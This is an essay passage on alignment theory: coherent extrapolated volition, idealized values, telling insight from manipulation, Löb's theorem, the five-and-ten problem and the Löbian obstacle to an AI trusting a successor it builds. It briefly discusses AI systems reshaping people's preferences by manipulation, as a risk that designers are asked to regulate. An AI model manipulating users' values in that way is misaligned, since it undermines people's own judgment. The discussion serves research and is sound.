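The rules can matter even more when the delegates represent different people. In an example from Thomas Cederborg, which Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023, a lottery makes one delegate dictator if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose one percent of the population want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If we score the best future 1 and an empty future 0, failure is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the other 99 percent. That is slightly worse than an empty future, so the one percent can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed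 that this rules out the lottery. It doesn't rule out parliaments, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on a rule that the designers must choose before extrapolating anyone's values.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered Sobel's objections in the comments on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay. To the objection that idealized versions of a person might disagree, he replied that the 2004 proposal already called for a range of possible outcomes, and he endorsed Bostrom's parliament as the best model so far. He thought the number of voices was a problem only if it exceeded what the available hardware could model. This addresses the computing power needed to include every voice, but not how to weigh them.

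Yudkowsky doubted that an adviser has to live a life in order to judge it. He said that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, but that this was no reason to give him any. He proposed that the adviser instead study an abstract model of each life and judge it by the person's present values, which include some concern for the desires she would develop. Such an adviser has no memories to lose or recover, which removes both the distortion and the risk of madness. Yudkowsky admitted that the difficulty then lay in constructing the adviser, and that he had no good idea how it could assess conscious experiences without having any.

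Judging by present values rules out heroin, but it may also rule out the convent if Maria could appreciate that life only after it had changed her. To accept the convent but reject heroin, the adviser needs a way to tell growth from corruption.

Yudkowsky traced the adviser's wish for our death to loss aversion, a bias that typically makes people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. To an adviser used to a well-being of 100, a life at 10 is a loss of 90, which feels like 180 if losses count double. An adviser that scored outcomes on a single scale would give a life at 10 a value of 10 and see a rise to 20 as an improvement. Yudkowsky argued that the AI would have to remove this bias anyway, because judging outcomes as gains and losses can also give people circular preferences.

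This is a good answer to the objection about death, and it doesn't depend on making the adviser fond of limited minds. But like his answer about heroin, it assumes that the AI can turn a person into an agent with one coherent scale of value.

### People have no stored utility function

Joe Carlsmith questions that assumption in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealization. This view had been his own best guess about what value is.

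Carlsmith contrasts humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and better informed and still check that the slot hadn't changed. But they wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to learn what it values, since they could read the slot.

Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. Our beliefs, desires, habits and intuitions are tangled together, and the idealization has to produce a set of coherent values from them. We can't require that it leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever the idealization produces. So although an extrapolation of Clippy's values would be easy to check, and Clippy doesn't need one, we have nothing to check an extrapolation of our own values against. Carlsmith grants that someone might dispute the assumption. It seems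 right for anyone who is seriously torn, but a man who wants water and has mistakenly picked up bleach is closer to Clippy.

A being with full information would also be very unlike us. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with an optimally efficient brain the size of a galaxy. This galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says the machines compute something humans have no concept for, a little like happiness or abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. He warns the ordinary Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or his values may have become alien to ours. If the procedure that made him was ideal, he is right by definition, but the ordinary Joe has no independent way to tell whether it was.

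In Yudkowsky's terms, the galaxy's wishes are at a very long distance. Under the cheesecake rule, we should be slow to follow such wishes and quicker to heed a warning. The rule is little help here, because the advice against puppies is a warning.

### Telling insight from manipulation

The same difficulty arises in cases that don't involve galaxies. Carlsmith supposes that a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would now call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. Her idealized self's values therefore depend on whether that self has read the novel, and someone must decide whether it has.

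Carl Shulman suggested to Carlsmith that we should distrust a method of persuasion if it would have worked just as well for any other message. An orator who can convince people of anything fails this test. But so does growing up somewhere, since most people become attached to their home town and would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there. Some manipulative influences may also pass the test, because they work only with their particular content.

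If a charming speaker persuades someone that two and two make five, we know something went wrong because the answer is four. Under the view Carlsmith examines, we can't check a change in someone's basic values this way, because there is no independent truth about them. The theories Enoch criticized share this feature.

### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers whether we could specify the right procedure without asking about anyone's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate. It would help Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. But Giovanni believes three things: that he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and full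 information wouldn't determine which one.

To specify that the ideal Giovanni is calm, or empathetic, or gives great weight to simple principles is to make a value judgment, and each such judgment needs a defence that doesn't rest on somebody's values. Extrapolating values also makes sense only for certain creatures. If we expanded an ant's mind until it knew everything, few people would say that the resulting mind reveals what the ant really wants.

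We could instead use the person's actual attitudes to choose the idealization procedure. If Giovanni trusts calm reflection more than his first reactions, we could idealize him accordingly. But he may be as divided about methods as he is about suits. Even if he isn't, we still need a reason to put his views about methods ahead of his other views. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us want her to act on the wish, but both are desires, and we need an argument that a desire about a desire has more authority. Relying on actual attitudes would also make it impossible to choose the wrong procedure, even though some people would pick one that stops all inquiry early and leaves them permanently deceived.

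A third answer is circular because it defines the right procedure as the one a person would choose once idealized. It responds to the objection that they would choose a different procedure if they were wiser.

### Circularity and indeterminacy

Suppose Giovanni can resolve his conflict either by thinking alone or by debating with other people. We can't identify his ideal self until we know which method is ideal, but under this definition the ideal method is the one his ideal self would choose. The definition therefore can't determine which method is ideal, even if we know everything about Giovanni.

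One can remove the circularity by looking for a method that Giovanni would still favour after using it. If F(P) is the method he would favour after using method P, the condition is F(P) = P. This condition is meaningful, but nothing guarantees that exactly one method meets it. For example, solitude and debate both meet it if each leads him to favour the method he just used, and neither does if each leads him to favour the other.

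The more likely problem is that too many procedures satisfy the self-ratification condition. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap", because a competent brainwasher could also make his victim approve of the brainwashing. The condition is no longer circular, but it doesn't determine a single answer, and some of the procedures that satisfy it have little to do with what the person cared about.

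The other two approaches, which use full information or a person's actual attitudes, are not circular because neither assumes the answer in advance. They may yield several answers or leave some conflicts unresolved, but they can still settle a great deal, whereas a circular definition settles nothing. For example, Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake whichever of them he listened to.

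He also describes the difficulty of deciding when reflection should stop. Ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, and another ten could check each step for a thousand years more. But he could also ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or someone to check the checkers. As with the patient who kept learning facts about her operation, the lack of a clear stopping point does no harm if longer reflection always reaches the same conclusion, but otherwise there may be no final verdict.

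Carlsmith ends by treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person may trust or ignore, so that she partly creates her values by choosing. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend can reject that self. This is sensible advice for a person, but it leaves open the AI designers' question of whose choices the machine should follow.

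### Small steps that endorse one another

Yudkowsky noticed the risk of circularity in 2004. He wrote that a person cannot ask how they would define wisdom if they were wiser, but can ask how they would define it after learning more and thinking faster. That slightly wiser self can then choose the next definition, and so on. Each stage uses only the judgment of the stage before, starting with the actual person.

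Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar suggestion in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He agreed that an idealized self's approval doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful guide for people in a bad position to reflect, such as those busy fending off a catastrophe. We could imagine versions of ourselves who are free of the danger and let them decide how to idealize further. Taking small steps, with the people at each step endorsing the next, might avoid the trouble with procedures that only endorse themselves.

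Consider a woman, Dana, who has inherited money and is torn between helping her sister and funding a clinic abroad. She would like to spend a week with her sister's family and a week at the clinic before deciding. Suppose that the first visit always affects her strongly, and that she then sees the second through the outlook she has just acquired. The share she would give her sister might change like this:

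| | At the start | After one week | After both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister first | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Clinic first | 50% | 20% | 30% |

By the end of either row, Dana has made the same two visits and endorsed every step, and no step is circular or dishonest. But she gives most of the money to her sister in one row and to the clinic in the other, and in both she is content with how she reached her decision.

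Her final values depend on the order of the visits because the second visit moves her less than the first. If each visit moved her by 30 points whenever it came, she would end at 50 percent in either order. Learning plain facts is more like this, at least for an ideal Bayesian, who rules out the same possibilities whichever fact she learns first. So whether stepwise idealization gives a single answer depends partly on how closely reflection resembles learning facts.

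Psychology gives some reason to expect that the outcome of reflection often depends on the order of its steps. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that after people choose between options, they value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain. They also cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the probabilities are identical. These results concern ordinary people and mostly brief decisions. They make it likely that order matters in the early steps of reflection, but they can't show that it would still matter after a thousand years of reflection.

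Christiano expected the simple version of the small-step method to lose its value quickly once it had dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, and he thought that even the easy steps involve value judgments. Early steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires, as the first visit does for Dana. The method avoids circularity but leaves some verdicts undetermined. It supports the verdicts that Dana would reach in either order, such as not burning the money. Where the two orders lead to different verdicts, an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal should leave the choice to her.

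### Extrapolated values in work since 2025

Several recent papers abandon the idea that human values extrapolate to a single endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that an idealized state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. It extends this criticism even to people who treat CEV as an unreachable limit, since they still give that limit authority over the present. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. It aims for AI systems that serve many people with different goals.

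*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) separates three questions that CEV tries to answer together: what the target should be, what people in fact want and what their actions will lead to, and what to do when the target changes. The paper recommends calling a system aligned only relative to a stated, testable target. This makes the claim checkable but leaves open Yudkowsky's original question of which target to state.

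Other researchers ask real people to reflect, instead of predicting what idealized people would say. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help users work out their values, on the view that people form preferences about unfamiliar situations by reflecting. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking users about an AI's answer when they receive it and again after they have seen the consequences, because their judgments change. In both approaches, the actual person can object at any point. But the questions may shape the answers, and a few conversations take people only slightly beyond their current values, where CEV was least controversial.

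Kanwal and Tran treat this influence as the main problem. They want designers to regulate how AI systems change people's preferences, so that the changes involve no manipulation and the people affected endorse them on reflection. This safeguard would be sensible if it let people object while their preferences were changing, but if it required only their approval at the end, the convert to egoism would meet it too.

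Some recent authors still want a standard above people's current preferences. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do and suggests that language models could help people look for a reflective equilibrium, in which their general principles and their judgments about cases fit together. But Giovanni could reach an equilibrium by giving up any one of his three beliefs, so he would still have to decide which one to give up.

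*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish could override, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Extrapolation also already depends on accuracy and competence to work out what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Honesty is different, because idealized people might approve of some well-meant deception. The paper accepts this and would still forbid the AI to deceive. That may well be wise, but it exempts one of the programmers' own values from extrapolation, which is what Yudkowsky designed the procedure to avoid.

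## Proofs and arguments about agents that know their own choices

Extrapolating a person's values means imagining that she knows more facts, including facts about what she will do. People know few such facts with certainty, but an omniscient agent would know all of them, and a machine that could read its own source code might deduce many. Several philosophers and logicians have argued that this knowledge interferes with choosing.

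### Whether an omniscient agent could deliberate

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that no agent could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. The argument starts from three premises:

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about at least one possible action.
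3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.

Suppose Nora is omniscient and will mow her lawn on Saturday. She already knows this, so asking herself whether to mow would be pointless. The same goes for everything else she might do. She therefore can't deliberate about anything, which contradicts the second premise.

Baker thinks the first premise is too strong. People often know what they will do because they have deliberated and decided, and this knowledge doesn't block deliberation. Baker therefore limits the premise to non-deliberative knowledge, such as knowledge from brain scans, psychological laws or an oracle. Baker also replaces knowledge with certainty. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, but he could be wrong this time, so he still has a reason to consider whether to finish it. The revised premise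 is that an agent cannot rationally deliberate about an action if she is non-deliberatively certain whether she will do it. An omniscient agent has this certainty about all her actions because she knows the state of her brain and the laws that govern it. She also knows she is omniscient, so she can dismiss any contrary evidence as misleading.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had summed up a similar idea as "Deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi held that a person who is deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to her options, because a rational agent who assigned any would have to make each one 0 or 1. Wlodek Rabinowicz criticized this argument in 2002, along with others that treat a mere probability as an obstacle to deliberation, and Levi replied in 2007. Rabinowicz's side fits ordinary life better. A man who thinks, from experience, that there is a 70 percent chance he will smoke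 after dinner can still ask himself whether to. If only certainty rules out deliberation, he could still deliberate even if he had only a small doubt about what he would do.

### Baker's answer to the charge of fatalism

David Hunt had objected that arguments of this kind require a rational agent to think like a fatalist. Nora may know that she will mow the lawn and still be able to leave it alone. If her mowing is not inevitable, it is hard to see why rationality should require her to treat it as inevitable.

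Baker replies that an omniscient agent would be right to think like a fatalist about her own actions:

1. Nora is certain that she will mow, and her evidence for this doesn't depend on her deliberating.
2. She can't choose to give up this belief. No new evidence could rationally change her mind, and people can't change their beliefs at will.
3. While she is certain that she will mow, she can't decide to do something else, because a perfectly rational mind never combines such a decision with such a certainty.
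4. She therefore can't decide otherwise from now on. Only luck could stop her from mowing, and since she will in fact mow, no such luck is coming.

Baker accepts that Nora might have decided to read instead, and would then have been certain of that. The argument concerns only the options she has once she is omniscient.

The third step works only if the agent is perfectly rational, because ordinary people sometimes make resolutions they are sure they won't keep. Baker considers this a defect, and says a perfectly rational mind would lack the bad habits that make it possible. So the argument doesn't show that a merely well-informed and sensible agent would have to be a fatalist.

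One could instead reject the second premise. Railton has argued that conscious reasoning is a backup for when our unreflective responses go wrong, and an agent who never goes wrong doesn't need one. Baker answers that Smith, at least, can't reject the premise this way. In Smith's theory, the ideal agent's desires have authority because they survive fully informed self-criticism, and criticizing one's own desires is a kind of deliberation.

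### Attempts to rescue the omniscient agent

Nora can't set aside what she knows about her own choices while she deliberates for the same reason that a teacher ignores his students' taste in music when he grades their papers. The teacher ignores it because it has nothing to do with the quality of the papers and might bias him. On Smith's theory, though, nothing is relevant or irrelevant to what Nora should do until we know what her ideal self would choose. Baker compares an archer who aims into the wind, which makes sense if the target is already in place, but not if we define the bull's-eye as the spot where a perfectly straight shot would land.

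We could also settle for an agent who is almost perfect. Baker sees no principled objection to this, but the agent could fall short of perfection in several ways. She could be ignorant of her own future, lack the power to control her desires by reflection, or deliberate despite what she knows, which would make her somewhat inconsistent. These three agents might give different advice, and without a scale for comparing their defects, any choice among them is arbitrary.

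Baker argues against theories that explain all practical reasons by the choices of an omniscient agent, mainly Smith's. Baker takes no position on Firth's account of morality or Railton's account of a person's good. Theories like these last two cover only some of our reasons for action, so their defenders may be able to appeal to some other reason for ignoring certain facts. The argument also applies less directly to coherent extrapolated volition, because Yudkowsky defines it by what people would want if they knew more, not if they knew everything.

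### A belief about one's own beliefs

Perfect self-knowledge can also cause trouble for beliefs. A person's credence in a statement is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Consider the following sentence, S:

*My credence in this sentence is below one half.*

Suppose Nora's credences are coherent and she always knows exactly what they are. If her credence in S is below one half, she knows this, so she knows that S is true, and her credence in it should be 1. If her credence is one half or more, she knows that S is false, and her credence should be 0. No credence in S is therefore stable, and Nora is like Scriven's predictor and avoider at once, because any prediction she makes about S makes itself false.

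A machine could create the same problem as S, so the problem is not just a trick of grammar. Suppose a scanner reads Nora's credence that a lamp will light at noon, and lights the lamp if and only if that credence is below one half. If she knows how the scanner works, she has no stable credence about the lamp either.

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) uses cases of this kind to argue that rational credences can be incoherent. The argument is appealing if we measure error as the squared distance between a credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If Nora's credences in S and its negation must add up to 1, the best she can do is 0.5 in each. S is then false, and her total error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she breaks the rules of probability by keeping her credence in S at 0.5 and raising her credence in its negation to 1, her total error falls to 0.25. But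 she would then accept bets that are certain to lose her money, like the person who paid $105 for two tickets when only one could pay out.

Another reply is to keep Nora's credences coherent but drop the assumption that she knows them exactly. Suppose she can know her credence in S to any finite number of decimal places, but can never be certain that it is exactly one half. She may then be certain that it lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and think it equally likely to be just above or just below one half. Her credence that it is below one half is then one half, the same as her credence in S, so she doesn't have to change it. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues took this approach in *Definability in probabilistic logic*. They proved that consistent assignments of this kind exist, but not how to compute one. *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a computable method of assigning probabilities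 to mathematical statements, handles a similar sentence about the method's own future probabilities in much the same way.

So it is contradictory to assume that an idealized agent has both coherent credences and exact self-knowledge. An agent can have either one without the other, and reducing its self-knowledge even very slightly is enough to avoid the contradiction.

### Löb's theorem

Some of the best-known results about self-knowledge in alignment research concern agents that act on proofs, and they depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can describe its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Löb's theorem shows that if such a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" for a particular statement P, it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this for every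 P, since it would then prove false statements as well as true ones.

Suppose a proof system could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't even prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

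The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Since L means that P follows from this, the system can prove P.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
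3. Combining this with the assumption, it proves "if L is provable, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can check that it has done so, and by step 3 it can conclude P.

Nothing in the proof depends on what P is about. P can therefore be a statement about what an agent will do.

### How an agent can prove that it should take less money

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a simple program that wrongly takes the five. The program is given its own source code and the rule that it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a limited time for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x is greater than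 y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

We would expect the search to fail, since ten is more than five. But let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable and the program searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. Five is more than nothing, so the program takes the five.
3. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
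4. It doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true as well.
5. Both halves of P are therefore true. We have shown that if P is provable, then P is true.
6. The program can go through these steps too, because they use only its own source code and the rule about the money. So it can prove "if P is provable, then P".
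7. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
8. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five.

The program makes no logical mistake and everything it proves is true, but it misuses P. It treats "if I take the ten, I get nothing" as a forecast of what would happen if it took the ten, when the statement is true only because it won't. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More reasoning doesn't help, and because the program never takes the ten, it never gets evidence that the forecast is wrong.

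Strictly, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, because a real program has to stop searching eventually. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves such a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the problem does not come from assuming unlimited computing power.

The program is biased because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. We could instead have it look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and then take the better option. In this simple case it would take the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But if we describe the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the program may find the spurious one first.

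### Whether uncertainty solves the five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can have a related problem. To calculate how likely it is to get a certain amount if it takes the ten, it can divide the probability that it takes the ten and gets that amount by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it will take the five, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. A Bayesian who is logically omniscient and knows her own source code would always have this problem, because she could deduce her own action.

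An agent that is slightly unsure what it will choose can do the calculation, but the answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that is nearly certain to take the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a robot with damaged circuits would probably suffer other disasters too. The robot therefore concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left. Its probabilities are well defined, but it has judged the right-hand path by what would happen if its circuits were damaged, even though they are working when it chooses.

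One could also make the agent occasionally try each action at random, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what happens when it takes the ten. This often works, but it fails when other people respond to how the agent usually behaves. Suppose someone who can read the agent's source code is hiring a security guard. A single random theft might be profitable and go unpunished. But if the agent would conclude from this that it should steal regularly, the employer would see that in the code and not hire it.

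An agent could also defy any proof that it will take a particular action by doing something else. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent that accepts such proofs risks acting on spurious ones, while an agent willing to defy them is vulnerable to "troll bridge" problems. In these problems, Löb's theorem can lead an agent to conclude that crossing a bridge would be disastrous, so it stays put when a sensible agent would cross.

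People have no such trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows she will take it may think she would have to be blind to take the five, but this strange prediction does no harm because it still favours the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we lack a good theory of what an agent should mean by "if I did this instead", not because they expect intelligent machines to fail at choosing between two bills. Expected utility theory needs such an account because it compares options by what would follow from each, so the problem is with the theory as a description of agents that understand themselves.

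### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied a more practical-sounding question. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. To do so, it must first prove that building the successor is safe. It might reason like this:

1. My successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
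2. So if it takes an action, there is a proof that the action is safe.
3. So if it takes an action, the action is safe.

The last step requires the AI to accept that its successor proves only true statements. If the successor uses the same formal system, the AI must accept this about its own proofs in general, which Löb's theorem rules out. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simpler illustration. A machine is allowed to perform an action once it has verified a certain statement. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine now knows that the statement is provable, but it can't conclude that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that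 the check will succeed.

An AI can't do the same with a successor, because it has to decide whether to build the successor before the successor has proved anything. It also can't expect to predict all the successor's proofs, since it would build the successor to find things it couldn't find itself.

The hope that each generation of self-improving AI can prove the next one safe in this way, with no loss of logical strength, depends on a contradictory idealization. No consistent system of the kind Löb's theorem covers can prove that everything it proves is true. The successor could still be safe, and someone could still have good reasons to trust it.

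### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to have the successor reason in a weaker system than the AI that builds it. Adding a rule to Peano arithmetic that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true gives a stronger system, which can endorse anything that reasons in plain Peano arithmetic. Repeating this gives a series of systems, each of which can endorse the one before it. But an AI that uses the third system can then build only a successor that uses the second, which can build only one that uses the first. Each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last, yet it can prove less, and the series soon runs out.

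Alternatively, Weaver considers letting the machine act when it has proved either the required statement or that the statement is provable. This solves the problem with the assistant but not some harder cases. Logicians can encode each possible proof as a number. For any number, the machine can show that "this number doesn't encode a proof that 0 = 1" is provable. Either the number doesn't encode such a proof, which a finite check would confirm, or it does, in which case the system is inconsistent and can prove anything. So the machine knows that every statement in this series is provable. But it can't conclude that no number encodes a proof that 0 = 1, because that would prove its own consistency. If its permission to act depended on that general conclusion, it couldn't act.

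Weaver's solution adds a new concept, assertibility, meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems, including this one, are assertible, which gives a general endorsement of its own reasoning. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. However, the machine can't assume in general that assertible statements are true, because that assumption would produce a contradiction. It also can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. To use the system, designers would have to let the machine act on statements that it has shown to be assertible but hasn't strictly shown to be true.

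*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens what the agent believes about itself. Its agents have strong evidence for their beliefs and never believe contradictions, but they don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. These assumptions fit human beings quite well, and the agents again give up some self-knowledge. Removing the theorem removes a barrier to trust, but the agent still needs a positive reason to believe that its successor will be right.

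### Agents that reason by probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that replacing proof with high probability in Löb's theorem makes it false. The probabilistic version would be that if an agent can show "if I am at least 90 percent confident of P, then P is true", it can also show P. Let P be "0 = 1". An agent with coherent credences is certain that 0 = 1 is false. If it knows that its credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can show that it isn't at least 90 percent confident that 0 = 1. It can therefore show that the "if" statement is true, because the first part is false, but 0 = 1 doesn't follow. A proof system can't use the same reasoning, because it can't prove that a proof of one statement rules out a proof of its negation.

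*Formalizing the presumption of independence* similarly suggests that a heuristic estimator, which would give estimates that later arguments can revise, could plausibly trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility and use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. The paper assumes that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan in which the agent modifies itself, there is then an equally good plan in which it only pretends to, and afterwards acts just as the modified agent would have. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it has worked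 out all its future choices in advance, so it hasn't had to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

In a second version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × 10 = $2, so it presses red. It would do better to become an agent that plans both choices together. To show that an agent that chooses one action at a time wouldn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such coordination problems arise. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption",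 since it amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good, and then look for weaker ones.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the value of proof-based agents. The book points out that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents don't maximize utility. It also calls logical certainty an illusion, because an agent has to assume some probabilities about its environment and the reliability of its own memory, which makes its proofs about the world no more reliable than a statistical calculation. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began, agreed that practical advanced AI will "almost certainly not be logic-based" but defended logic as a tool for studying how any intelligent system should handle logical uncertainty.

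That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it limits what we can conclude from the Löbian obstacle about actual AI systems. Suppose a company tests a new model and estimates a one percent chance of serious failure. It has not claimed that all the model's conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't count against its estimate, and the quality of the estimate depends on the tests.

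## Proofs about logical omniscience

Agents that reason by probability may avoid the Löbian obstacle, but the standard rules of probability also require an agent to be certain of every theorem that follows from what it already accepts, and no machine can meet that requirement.

An agent must be logically omniscient if its probabilities follow two rules. The first is that every logical truth has a probability of 1. The second is that when two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

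### Why no program can be logically omniscient

Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs and their outputs. Suppose that it is consistent and that some program assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, follows the two rules and is certain of the axioms. The program then assigns probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable sentence, meaning one whose negation is provable.

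We could build a second program, R, that rounds these probabilities. R answers "yes" to a sentence if its probability is above one half and "no" otherwise. (If the first program supplies only approximate values, one decimal place will do.) R always stops, and it answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. It may answer either way when a sentence is neither. But no program can do even this much:

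1. Let D be the sentence "R answers 'no' to this sentence". Arithmetic can express D because it can refer to its own sentences by number.
2. Suppose R answers "no" to D. Then D is true, and writing out R's computation step by step proves it. D is therefore provable, so R should have answered "yes".
3. Suppose R answers "yes". Then D is false, and the same kind of record refutes it, so R should have answered "no".
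4. R has to give one of these answers, and both are wrong, so R can't exist. The first program can't exist either.

Scriven's argument about free choice required a predictor and an avoider who could each do the calculations needed against the other, but he gave no reason to think such a pair could exist. Here, anyone who has the program R can construct the sentence that defeats R.

An agent with beliefs about all of arithmetic therefore cannot be both computable and logically omniscient. This holds even if the agent needs only high confidence instead of certainty. If a program gave every theorem a probability of at least 90 percent and every refutable sentence at most 10 percent, rounding its answers would still produce R. The contradiction can be avoided by narrowing the subject. A program can use a truth table to check any statement built from "and", "or" and "not", and for any finite list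 of arithmetical sentences there is a program that stores the right answers.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove the incompatibility differently. Given such probabilities, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. The result would be a consistent set of answers to every arithmetical question, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one.

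They also found that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each sentence, and that these guesses converge on probabilities that meet the standard. For finite beings, they consider this no better than failing outright, because nobody can tell at any step how close the current guess is, or whether it is too high or too low.

Haim Gaifman proposed a more demanding ideal, in which the probability of a claim about all numbers equals the limit of the probabilities that it holds for the first ten numbers, the first hundred, and so on. An agent who met this condition and accepted Peano's axioms would be certain of every arithmetical truth, including those the axioms can't prove. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so even an endless series of guesses couldn't converge to them.

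### Omniscience as a limit

The proof doesn't refute arguments that treat omniscience as a limit that machines approach as they get faster. The idealization is harmless for Savage's bet because a finite computation can determine any given digit of π. We can therefore say that faster agents will do better at the bet without supposing that any agent is omniscient.

Treating a logically omniscient agent as the limit of faster and faster machines causes trouble when the agent has a property that none of the machines has. However fast a machine is, there are theorems it hasn't proved, so it could still learn something by thinking for longer or by consulting a machine that has thought about other things. An omniscient agent has nothing to learn in either way, and an argument that relies on this applies only to the omniscient agent.

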